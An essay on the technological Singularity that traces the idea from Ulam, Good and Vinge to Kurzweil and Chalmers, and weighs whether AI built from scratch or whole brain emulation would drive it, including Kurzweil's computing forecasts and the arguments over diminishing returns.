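# The Singularity: artificial intelligence or whole brain emulation as its driver

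## What the Singularity is, and the two routes to it

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes so fast that human affairs could not continue as before. In most versions of the idea, machine intelligence is the main driver, because once machines can do the work of the scientists and engineers who build them, human brains no longer limit the pace of progress. Engineers might create such machines by designing or training an artificial intelligence (AI) from scratch, or by whole brain emulation, which means copying a particular person's brain into software and running the copy on a computer. People who take the Singularity seriously disagree about which will happen first, and their view affects when they expect the Singularity and what they fear from it.

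### Where the word comes from

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops behaving normally. For example, 1/x grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and it has no value at zero. An early use of the word to describe human history appears in Ulam's (1958) obituary of his friend, *John von Neumann*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and modern computing, about accelerating technology and changing ways of life, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". The remark is one sentence long and doesn't mention intelligent machines.

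The British statistician I. J. Good (1962) imagined building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, scaling it up to that of a human baby, educating it, teaching it how it was built, and then asking it to design a larger and more economical machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) presented the argument in the form people still quote. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control, a condition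 that some later quotations leave out.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction novelist, called this a singularity in a column for *Omni* magazine in January 1983. Good had not called it that. In a passage reproduced in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, Vinge predicted a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". His worry was partly professional. He wrote that a novelist who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back and keep the world intelligible.

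Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought von Neumann seemed to have had ordinary technical progress in mind. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and thought that without it the world would merely have more technical riches than it could absorb. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then brought the term to a mass readership with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* quotes his definition, which is closer to Ulam's sentence than to Vinge's definition. It describes a future period of technological change so rapid and deep that human life "will be irreversibly transformed". Kurzweil argues from growth curves across many technologies and predicts that the Singularity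 will occur in 2045.

### What people mean by it

By this time the word stood for several claims, some of which could be true even if others were false. According to *Models of singularity* (2011), even Vinge's 1993 essay mixes several meanings, and some critics would rather drop the term. The explainer site AISafety.info reports that people who work on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or humanity intend, no longer use the term much.

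Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, tried to clear this up in an essay on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (MIRI, 2007). He identified three schools of thought and described a core claim and a strong claim for each.

- **Accelerating change** is the school of Kurzweil. Its core claim is that technology feeds on itself, so that the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. The strong claim is that progress follows curves smooth enough to date future inventions, AI included.
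- **The event horizon** is Vinge's school. Minds better than ours will make a future different in kind from anything before it. In the strong version that future is wholly unpredictable, because to know where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue.
- **The intelligence explosion** is the school of Good and of Yudkowsky himself. Intelligence makes technology, so technology that improves intelligence closes a loop. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until minds far beyond the human level exist.

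The core claims support one another, but the strong claims conflict. If someone extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict something about 2099, Vinge's school holds that nobody can make such a prediction, and Good's school expects the old pace to stop holding at exactly that point. The chess example is also weaker than it looks, because a spectator who cannot name Deep Blue's next move can still say who will win.

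In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers sorts the same uses by how much they assert. In the loose sense, the word means ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences. In the strict sense, it means a point at which speed and intelligence go to infinity. Chalmers reserves the word for a core sense between these two, Good's intelligence explosion, which does not require that machines also get faster or that anything become infinite.

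This choice of definition already biases the comparison between AI and emulation. If software copies of human brains existed in enormous numbers and thought a thousand times faster than people, but were no cleverer than the people they came from, that would be a Singularity in the loose sense. It would not yet be one in Chalmers's core sense, because he does not count extra speed as extra intelligence. The economist Robin Hanson has described an economy of this kind. Vinge called this condition "weak superhumanity" and doubted that it would reveal much about what stronger minds could do. He suggested that a dog's mind run very fast for a thousand dog years might still produce no human insight.

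### Smarter, faster, more numerous

Machines can outgrow people in intelligence, in speed or in number, and the argument for each kind of growth is different.

Good's argument about intelligence has a gap. Hanson pointed out on the Extropians mailing list in November 1996 that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter minds would take longer to make each improvement. Yudkowsky replied that his argument did not need the extra intelligence, because speed alone would be enough.

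The speed argument starts from computing speed that doubles every two years while human engineers do the work. Now let machines as capable as those engineers take over, running on the chips that they design. The first doubling takes them two years. After it they think twice as fast, so the next two years of work, as they experience it, pass in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, then three months, and so on. The total is

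2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years.

After n doublings, the machines run 2ⁿ times as fast as at the start, and 4 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ) years have passed. After ten doublings, they are about a thousand times faster, and the infinitely many remaining doublings all happen in the last day and a half or so of the four years. Chalmers adds a variant in which each generation is also 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, so that speed and intelligence both pass every finite level within the four years.

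The arithmetic is right, but no physical process could follow it to the end. The twentieth doubling would leave the machines two minutes to design, manufacture and install new hardware. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a processor of any given size has a minimum cycle time, and a finite supply of energy allows only a finite amount of computing. Chalmers observes that relativity and quantum mechanics rule out indefinite doubling, and that limited energy would do so even in a classical universe. He also thinks it unlikely that human brains are anywhere near the physical limits. The argument therefore still supports a steep climb towards a limit that may be very far above us.

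It is less clear whether the climb would be that steep. Replying on the same mailing list, Hanson (1996) objected that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that Yudkowsky had given no detailed argument that power doubles every two *subjective* years. The second objection weakens the four-year figure more. If progress in chips depends partly on building factories and waiting for experiments, faster thinkers will spend much of their time waiting, and the doubling times will not shorten on schedule. Yudkowsky later gave up the argument from hardware trends, and Chalmers notes that Yudkowsky's web article setting it out is now labeled "obsolete".

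Growth in numbers had its own mathematics a decade earlier. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what happens when money buys artificial computer scientists who then make computers cheaper. Let c be the size of the research community, people and machines together, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on machine researchers. Two assumptions do the work:

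- dc/dt = Rx: the community grows as fast as the money can buy new members.
- d(ln x)/dt = Ac: the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff set A at about 0.17, so that a community of the original size would double x every four years, as he took it to do in 1985.

Together they give dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. Because of the squared term, c reaches infinity at a definite date, whereas a quantity that grows in proportion to its own size, as savings do at compound interest, stays finite at every date. If R is 0.1, meaning that a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to a tenth of the human community, c reaches infinity after about eleven years.

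Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity his equations predicted. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations have broken down, and the weak point in his was the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper exponentially. He still thought the research community was very likely to grow a hundredfold within those eleven years. Numbers could grow easily because, although the first intelligent machine would be expensive to train, its memory could be copied to the next one, making that one very cheap to train. A brain in software could be copied in the same way, so both routes allow this kind of growth.

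### The routes

In 1993, Vinge listed four ways to reach superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He did not list emulation, but he thought amplifying human intelligence was probably easier than building pure AI, because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. Emulation extends this idea, since it would copy the brain's entire working design and run it on a machine.

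*AI from scratch* is machine intelligence that engineers design or train without copying a brain. Today's large language models, which learn from vast quantities of text, are an example. Their makers choose a general learning method, the data and the amount of computing power, and don't need a map of anyone's neurons.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines *whole brain emulation* as an attempt to build a computational model that matches a brain's internal causal dynamics at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Researchers would have to record how neurons behave in a living brain, map the brain's structure, then build a running model and connect it to a real or simulated body. The mapping destroys the original brain, because technicians chemically fix it after death, cut it into extremely thin slices and image them. Software then traces the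 neurons from slice to slice. The finished map of neurons and connections is called a connectome. When the brain belongs to a particular person, the whole procedure is also called "uploading". Each running copy is *an* emulation.

*Neuromorphic AI* lies between the two routes. It borrows principles from the brain without copying any one brain, so it would not have any particular person's memories or character. The line between it and AI from scratch is vague, because the artificial neural networks behind language models began as simplified models of real neurons. Good's approach was also near this line. He held that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the human brain, human thought, or both, and he devoted much of his 1965 paper to a theory of how groups of brain cells embody memory and meaning.

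### Simulation and emulation

Zanichelli and colleagues follow a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008 between simulation and emulation. A *simulation* matches the original's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An *emulation* matches them by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at the chosen level of detail. A language model can already imitate a person's writing, but it is not a crude emulation of that person because it does not carry out the causal steps in the person's brain.

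Their example is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model learns the statistical patterns of the text and can reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory from the structure that stores it, or report that it was not there. Training the model further on the same diary would not help, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it.

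A model can be an emulation in this sense, because it implements the right sort of internal process, and still predict the brain's behaviour badly. Zanichelli and colleagues treat faithfulness as a separate quantity, which researchers have to measure against the living brain. The phrase "a chosen level" also leaves open the hardest scientific question, which is whether a neuron-by-neuron copy would be enough or the model must go down to individual molecules. Experts disagree about this. Chalmers requires only that an emulation reproduce internal processes in enough detail to give approximately the same behaviour. That weaker standard is enough for an argument about whether machines can be intelligent, but probably not for a person who hopes to survive as software.

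### What turns on the route

If AI built from scratch brings about the Singularity, the date depends on learning methods, computing power and money, and doesn't depend on completing the neuroscience. Whole brain emulation can't bring it about until microscopes are good enough, researchers have traced the brain's connections (the connectome), and biologists know which details of a brain matter.

The two routes also differ in their dangers, though people disagree about which is safer. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that AI with an architecture like our own would be easier to align with human values. Vinge suspected that a mind built *de novo* might be far more benign than an amplified human one with "a kernel based on fang and talon", because humans are shaped by millions of years of deadly competition. Kurzweil hardly treats the two routes as rivals. Chalmers points out that Kurzweil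 bases his date for human-level AI on an estimate of when computers will be able to emulate an entire human brain.

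## The view that all technologies accelerate together

Kurzweil expects one process to deliver both AI and brain emulation, so he doesn't choose between them. Cheaper computing makes better brain scanners possible, researchers use the scans to learn how the brain works, and AI built on those principles then helps to design better computers. He thinks that by the time anyone can copy a whole person into software, most people will already do most of their thinking on machines connected to their brains.

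### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, calls this process the law of accelerating returns and applies it to the evolution of both living things and technology. An evolutionary process uses the products of one stage to build the next. For example, engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, while engineers in 2005 used computers that filled in many details of the next design. Because each gain makes the next one easier, capability multiplies by a fixed factor in each period, whereas most people intuitively expect it to grow by a fixed amount.

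In a second loop, a technology that works well attracts more money and more people, which shortens the doubling time itself. Kurzweil's main evidence is the number of calculations per second that a given sum of money buys. By his account, this number took three years to double at the start of the twentieth century, two years in the middle of the century, and about one year by 2005. Such growth is faster than exponential but still finite at every date, unlike the growth in Solomonoff's equations. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil (2006) wrote that his use of "singularity" does not imply a point of infinity.

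Individual technologies reach their limits, and Kurzweil builds this into the law. Each one follows an S-curve: it improves slowly at first, then very fast, then levels off. Another method then takes over and improves faster and further. Computing has used five methods in turn: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the fifth. Kurzweil expected a sixth, three-dimensional computing with molecules, to follow.

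He then extends the law from computing to every information technology, a category he expects will eventually include the whole economy. This lets him predict dates for advances in neuroscience. He reports that the resolution of brain scanners doubles every year, and that databases of brain scans and models grow at about the same rate. *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, keeps the law and gives the same reason for it.

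### How much a brain computes

To turn a price curve into a date for human-level machines, Kurzweil needs to know how much computing a brain does. He estimates that about 10¹⁶ calculations per second should be enough to do what a human brain does, and that copying a particular person's brain would take about 10¹⁹.

The lower figure comes from working models of brain regions. The neuroscientist Lloyd Watts, for instance, built software that locates and identifies sounds, based on the cells and connections of the auditory system. If such a model performs as well as the region it imitates, the computing it uses is a fair estimate of what the region needs, and one can scale that up to the whole brain. Kurzweil's estimates of this kind begin at about 10¹⁴, and he settles on a more cautious 10¹⁶. Two other numbers in his book, multiplied together, end up close by. A brain has about 10¹⁴ connections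 between neurons, and a neuron manages about 200 transactions a second:

10¹⁴ × 200 = 2 × 10¹⁶.

The higher figure includes the complicated behaviour inside each connection and each branch of a neuron, which a functional model leaves out. Simulating that behaviour takes about a thousand times as much computing.

His estimate of memory is rougher. He supposes that an expert has mastered about 100,000 "chunks" of knowledge, as a chess master has mastered board positions, and that these make up one per cent of everything the person knows, which gives a total of 10⁷ chunks. Based on his own work on pattern-recognition software, he allows a million bits for each chunk, or 10¹³ bits in all. Recording the state of every connection would take 10¹⁸ bits, a hundred thousand times more.

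IEEE Spectrum's *The Consciousness Conundrum* is sceptical of the picture of the brain as a computer with messy wiring, in which neurons resemble transistors and their electrical spikes are the basic units of information. If much of the brain's work happens at a finer scale, even an estimate of 10¹⁹ could be too low. But exponential growth limits the effect of such errors on the predicted date. A thousandfold error amounts to ten doublings, so if computing power per dollar doubles yearly, it moves the date by only ten years.

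### From computing power to dates

Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by around 2020, partly by harnessing idle computers on the internet for a gain of a hundredfold or more. He allowed about another decade for the software, so he predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, meaning that a judge conversing with it by text could not tell it from a person. He thought the computing power and scanners needed for uploading would be ready in the early 2030s, and he called the end of that decade a conservative date for success.

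Kurzweil's 2045 date for the Singularity comes from a different calculation. He assumed that the world would spend $1 trillion a year on computing by 2030, and that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s. A year's spending would then buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, which equals his estimate for all of humanity (10¹⁰ people at 10¹⁶ each). He did not consider this a profound enough change to be the Singularity. By the mid-2040s, however, he expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ calculations per second, so a year's spending would buy 10³⁵, a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

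Kurzweil's result is an amount of computing, but he describes it as an amount of intelligence. Hanson's objection to Yudkowsky, that computer power is not the same as smartness, also applies here. Kurzweil agrees that hardware is necessary but not sufficient, and he looks to the brain for what else is needed.

### Learning from brains, copying one, and merging

Kurzweil hopes to learn how the brain performs tasks such as catching a ball. Children do this without solving the differential equations needed to calculate the ball's path and their own movements. The cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain, appears to translate the ball's movement across the field of vision directly into movements of the arms and legs. An engineer who understands this method can build it into a robot without copying any particular child's brain. The cerebellum holds more than half of the brain's neurons, but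 it has only a few types of cell and repeats one basic wiring pattern billions of times, so Kurzweil sees no need to record every repetition. He wants researchers to find the principles region by region, improve on them, and run them on much faster hardware, which would produce neuromorphic AI.

Copying a particular person is different from building a machine that uses the brain's principles, because that person's memories and character depend on details that researchers discard when they look for principles. An upload of Jane Smith would have to convince a judge that it is Jane Smith, not just that it is human. Kurzweil (2000) described a scan of his own brain, running on a computer in 2035, that would require researchers to understand the local processes but not necessarily how the whole brain works. By 2005 he thought this was possible in theory but unlikely in practice. Researchers have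 to know which molecules matter and which details are noise, and he thought they could confirm this only by building a working model of human intelligence. This is why his date for AI comes about ten years before his date for uploading. *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) defends a position closer to Kurzweil's earlier one, since scanning allows people to simulate systems they don't understand. Cannon is right that people can copy a circuit without knowing what it is for, but somebody must still decide what the scanner should record.

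Kurzweil expects a gradual merger of people and AI to transform civilisation more than either of these. In his account, AI never competes with people because it becomes part of those who use it. In the 2005 version, nanobots, robots small enough to travel through the brain's capillaries, would begin to add artificial capacity to people's brains in the 2020s. They would start with memory and the processing of the senses, then take on skills and reasoning. By the 2040s the biological part would hardly matter, and people would have uploaded themselves "never quite noticing the transfer". In the 2024 version, the outer layers of the brain would connect to computers in the cloud during the 2030s, and human minds would expand millions of times over by 2045.

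### The predictions after twenty years

Kurzweil reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing in 2023 as in 2005, after inflation, and concludes that the world has "kept on schedule for the Singularity". His earlier book implied a larger gain. Doubling every year would have multiplied computing per dollar by about 260,000 over those eighteen years. The actual figure amounts to a doubling every sixteen months, the rate he now gives. By 2020, the slower pace alone would have left $1,000 worth of hardware with less than a tenth of the computing power that yearly doubling would have produced. He also expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, but by his own figures it has grown.

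This affects the 2045 date more than any other. To go from 10¹⁷ calculations per second for $1,000 in the early 2030s to 10²⁶ in the mid-2040s, the computing that $1,000 buys would have to double about every five or six months. If it doubles every sixteen months, the same increase takes forty years and ends in the 2070s. Spending ten times as much would shorten that by only a little over four years. Kurzweil still predicts 2045, but he now explains the date by the millionfold expansion of human minds rather than a billionfold surplus of computing.

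His date for AI has done much better. He first gave 2029 for the Turing test in 1999, when many observers thought no machine would ever pass it. He recounts that a 2018 survey of AI experts still pointed to about 2060 for human-level machine intelligence. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected it in the 2040s or 2050s while he was writing early drafts of the 2024 book, but by May 2022 their consensus was 2029. It is unclear what would count as success. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of his forecasts, quotes him as saying that AI will by 2029 "do everything that any human being can do", but a machine could pass as human in a text conversation long before it could do that.

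The other technologies have moved at very different speeds. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen roughly 33,000-fold since the first book, a greater improvement than computing has made. Kurzweil expected nanobots to scan working brains from the inside in the 2020s, but in 2026 nobody can do this. The merger of people with AI depends on nanobots or some equally intimate connection, and its predicted date has slipped by about ten years while the date for AI has not changed. If AI reaches the human level well before that connection exists, it will be separate from people for a time, and nothing will support the promise that it won't compete with them.

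### What present AI owes to neuroscience

Kurzweil expected reverse engineering of the brain to supply much of the software for human-level AI, but the history of the field in his 2024 book suggests that most of it came from elsewhere. Present AI descends from networks of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds up the results, and fires if the total passes a threshold. Training changes the weights until the network gives the right answers. Kurzweil writes that researchers devised these simplified neurons before they understood in detail how biological networks are organised.

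In 1964, when Kurzweil was still at school, he visited Frank Rosenblatt, who had built an early one-layer network called the Perceptron. It could recognise printed letters but failed when their size or typeface changed. Rosenblatt told him that adding many layers should fix this, but died in 1971 without having tested the idea. Kurzweil attributes the long wait that followed to a shortage of training data and computing power. Computing power per dollar rose about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016, and networks with many layers became practical without anyone needing to scan a brain.

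There is a good case that studying the brain has helped artificial intelligence. The brain was the reason to believe that intelligence could come from many simple connected units, at a time when the main alternative was to write down an expert's rules one by one. More specifically, convolutional networks, which led the breakthrough in image recognition, use an arrangement that David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found in the visual cortex of cats, where cells respond to small patches of the scene and later cells combine their signals. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, owes much to the study of animals. But these ideas are decades old and quite general. The standard training method, backpropagation, sends errors backwards through the network in a way that has no clear counterpart in the brain, and the design behind today's language models came from engineers working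 on machine translation.

Neuroscience gave AI important ideas early on, but the detailed brain scanning Kurzweil relied on has contributed little so far. He can reply that deep learning is re-creating the powers of the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, whether or not the engineers intended it. Even if he is right, engineers who discover the brain's methods independently do not improve the microscopes used for scanning. The link between scanning and AI was the reason to expect AI and whole brain emulation at about the same time, and without it they could arrive decades apart.

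### The complexity brake

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves disputed this view in *MIT Technology Review* in October 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, and that the only ways to get the software are to understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch. The first would require a massive acceleration of science to succeed by 2045. Allen and Greaves expected progress to slow instead, an effect they called the complexity brake. In a passage that appears in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they observe that the closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find, so its structure gets harder to understand as knowledge grows.

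In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read the book and had not answered its arguments. The main argument is that the brain's basic design must be fairly simple, however complex an adult brain looks under a microscope, because the genome contains so little information. Human DNA holds about 800 million bytes, but Kurzweil calculates that only 30 to 100 million remain without the repetitions, which made the genome smaller than Microsoft Word. A little more than half of that describes the brain at the start of life, and the billionfold increase in complexity after that comes from experience.

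This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks every part of the brain is a separate puzzle. But a short description can still be very hard to recover from what it produces. Kurzweil himself notes, in discussing data compression, that a few words can specify the first million binary digits of pi, yet most compression programs would find no pattern in them. The genome's size also doesn't help anyone who wants to upload a person, because a person's individuality lies largely in the information that experience added to the brain.

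Kurzweil also says that colleagues who expect the work to take a century are assuming that today's pace will stay constant. But he can show doubling only in scanner resolution and database size, and Allen and Greaves could accept both, since they claim that more data reveals more to explain. Neither side has a measure of how well the brain is understood. Meanwhile, AI has advanced by the last of Allen's approaches, building from scratch, where the brain's complexity is no obstacle. The complexity brake is now mainly an argument about emulation and any AI that depends on advances in neuroscience. Whether AI research itself brings diminishing returns is a separate question, which belongs to the debate over AI from scratch.

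### Flattening curves and chosen milestones

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with growth curves, objects to the law itself. He argues that growth in nature follows S-curves, whose first half looks just like an exponential. Every curve that makes up Kurzweil's overall curve levels off, and Modis sees no reason why the overall curve should not level off too. Kurzweil accepts that exponential trends end, as rabbit population growth did in Australia, but says the limit for computing is extremely remote. He estimates that a kilogram of matter could perform about 10⁴² calculations per second without giving off much heat, compared with 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ for a brain of roughly the same weight.

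That establishes the upper limit on growth, but Modis is asking when growth will slow. Rabbits stop multiplying when they run short of grass, long before they reach any limit set by the laws of physics. The record since 2005 fits neither man's view well. Sixteen months is slower than Kurzweil led his readers to expect, and his sixth kind of computing has not replaced the integrated circuit. But sixteen months is still faster than the two years of the mid-twentieth century, so the trend is hard to describe as flattening.

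Another objection is that Kurzweil's chart of history, in which key events arrive ever faster from the Big Bang to the internet, depends on who picks the events. Kurzweil replies that he used lists from fifteen thinkers and reference works with different criteria, and that all of them show the same trend. But the lists could share a bias. A historian might list one event from a billion years ago, one from a hundred million, one from ten million, and so on down to ten years ago, because recent events are better known and seem to matter more. Each gap would be a tenth of the one before it, so the chart would show perfect acceleration. A historian with the same habit in 1900 would have found everything speeding up towards 1900. Using fifteen lists cannot correct this bias, because their compilers all looked back from roughly the same point in time.

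Some of the acceleration must still be real. By Kurzweil's figures, about 2.9 billion years passed between the first life on Earth and the first multicellular organisms, and no choice of milestones will make the history of technology that slow. The price of computing is better evidence than the chart because it rests on recorded prices and speeds and doesn't require judging which events were important. However, it covers only computing, and Kurzweil's critics dispute whether neuroscience keeps pace with it.

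## The case for artificial intelligence as the driver

Kurzweil's account requires computing, brain scanning and much else to advance together. The case for AI built from scratch depends on a single loop, in which AI systems become good enough at AI research to build better AI systems, which then do the research even faster. I. J. Good briefly described this loop in 1965. Whether AI drives the Singularity depends on whether the loop would sustain itself and whether researchers can start it before anyone emulates a brain.

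### Good's argument in three premises

Chalmers rebuilt Good's argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. He distinguishes three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse. He then needs three premises:

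- Equivalence: there will be AI before long.
- Extension: if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
- Amplification: if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Together the premises imply that there will be superintelligence. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. Each premise also assumes that there is no "defeater", meaning anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Examples are a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest. But if machines could not design anything cleverer than themselves, that would refute a premise and would not count as a defeater.

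Chalmers supports the equivalence premise with an argument from emulation. The brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws. People will eventually be able to emulate that machine, and the emulation will be an AI because it will behave roughly as the brain does. Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary algorithm can reproduce, and Hubert Dreyfus objected that it does not work by manipulating symbols according to rules. Chalmers answers that engineers could build a machine that uses the same quantum or non-symbolic processes. John Searle and Ned Block doubt that even an accurate emulation would have a mind. Chalmers sets this doubt aside and measures intelligence by behaviour alone, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. He takes more seriously the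 possibility that something nonphysical affects the brain's behaviour and cannot be reproduced, though he sees little evidence for this.

Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. But the fact that intelligence evolved here is weak evidence about how hard it is to produce, because anyone who asks the question must live on a planet where it evolved, however unlikely that was. Nick Bostrom makes this point in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that the 2014 discussion guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reproduces. He also estimates that rerunning evolution on a computer would take between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years, where a FLOPS-year is a year of computing at one calculation per second, and he considered this out of reach for about a century. One participant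 in the discussion replied that the existing method for training neural networks could reduce this by ten orders of magnitude, because it calculates how each weight should change instead of waiting for a lucky mutation.

### The two roles of emulation

The emulation argument shows that human-level AI is possible even if nobody ever works out what intelligence is. It gives Chalmers little support beyond that, because his extension premise requires what he calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the usual way to create human-level intelligence, isn't extendible in this sense, because getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses.

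Brain emulation has the same limitation. If early emulations are crude, better scanning would make them cleverer, but only up to the level of the original, because a perfect copy of Jane Smith's brain is exactly as clever as Jane Smith. Chalmers lists several ways around this. Emulations could run on faster hardware or work in large groups, engineers could modify them, and researchers could study them to learn how thinking works. In each case, the extra intelligence has to come from something other than emulation.

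Developers can improve a machine learning system by enlarging the network, adding data or refining the learning algorithm. GPT-3 was basically a scaled-up GPT-2, as Eth and Davidson (2025) point out in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, but it could hold a conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. In 2010, Chalmers thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He doubted that people would program an AI line by line and thought learning or artificial evolution more promising. He was right about learning, which has proved extendible in the sense his argument requires.

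AI could therefore be the driver even if emulation came first. Emulated researchers might reach human-level machine intelligence, then use their speed to find an extendible method that would take them to superintelligence. One could fairly reply that the emulations would then be the driver. Which view is right depends on whether "the Singularity" is meant in Chalmers's core sense or in the loose one.

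### Reasons to expect AI first

On Bostrom's account, no emulation can run until scanning, modelling and hardware are all ready. Most of the work is scaling up existing tools, such as microscopes, so observers can see roughly how much remains. AI has no comparable list of requirements. Bostrom discusses a "seed AI", a modest program that improves its own design until it becomes impressive, and such a program could in principle follow from one good idea. AI could therefore arrive early in a way that emulation couldn't, but it could also arrive very late, because nobody can predict when someone will have that idea.

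Another reason to expect AI first is that research on brains yields partial knowledge long before it yields a working copy. Engineers who take only a few key insights from the brain may produce an AI that is very unlike a human, and they can do so as soon as those insights are good enough. Convolutional networks came about in roughly this way. People working towards emulation may therefore help AI arrive before they finish.

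Yudkowsky's reason is that a brain would be hard to improve beyond the human level, because it did not evolve to be modified. He has compared the task to turning a living bird, in stages and without killing it, into something as large and fast as a jumbo jet. Building a jet from scratch is also hard, but less so. Emulation would remove part of the difficulty, because technicians could restore a saved copy after a failed change, but they would still be working on a tangled design that they might not understand.

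Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion*, claim that there is a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow through an intelligence explosion. These claims require that the first system to reach human level can be improved, which favours software its makers can rewrite, but they don't require that system to be AI built from scratch.

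Bostrom and Vincent Müller surveyed experts on which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, letting them choose more than one. None of the respondents from the 100 most cited authors in AI chose whole brain emulation, but 46 per cent of participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence did. The groups gave very similar answers on the other approaches. The zero is limited evidence against emulation, because these respondents were experts in AI rather than microscopy, and the question was about useful contributions rather than which route would finish first.

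### Whether the gains shrink

The amplification premise contains Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, which Chalmers develops by induction. Suppose humans build a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent than they are. If that machine and each of its successors can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, the 49th generation will be more than a hundred times as intelligent as humans. The process doesn't have to continue for ever, and one type of machine that can keep building better machines of its own type is enough.

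The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. He gives an example of how this might fail. A 10 per cent gain might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total is

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21.

In this endless series, each machine is cleverer than the one that designed it, yet none is more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines, but the example shows that it might not.

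How fast the gains shrink matters a great deal. If each generation's gain were 10 per cent divided by the generation's number (10 per cent, 5 per cent, 3.3 per cent, 2.5 per cent and so on), intelligence would eventually pass any limit, but it would take more than 600 generations to double.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He still expects a 10 per cent gain in ability to lead to breakthroughs that improve the next generation by more than 10 per cent. He observes that a fairly small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person meant that Turing could design a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. This is thin support for a claim about many successive generations, because Turing's case covers only one step, early in the history of computing, before anyone had made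 the easy discoveries.

He also replies that a limited increase in intelligence, combined with a large increase in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion. That is plausible, but it removes some of AI's advantage over emulation, because a modified emulation could offer something close to a very fast mind slightly above the human level.

Jesse Prinz (2013) thinks the argument proves too much, because its reasoning would imply that the singularity already exists. He considers the most serious problem to be that human life may end before anyone creates a singularity. Chalmers can accept this, since extinction is clearly a defeater.

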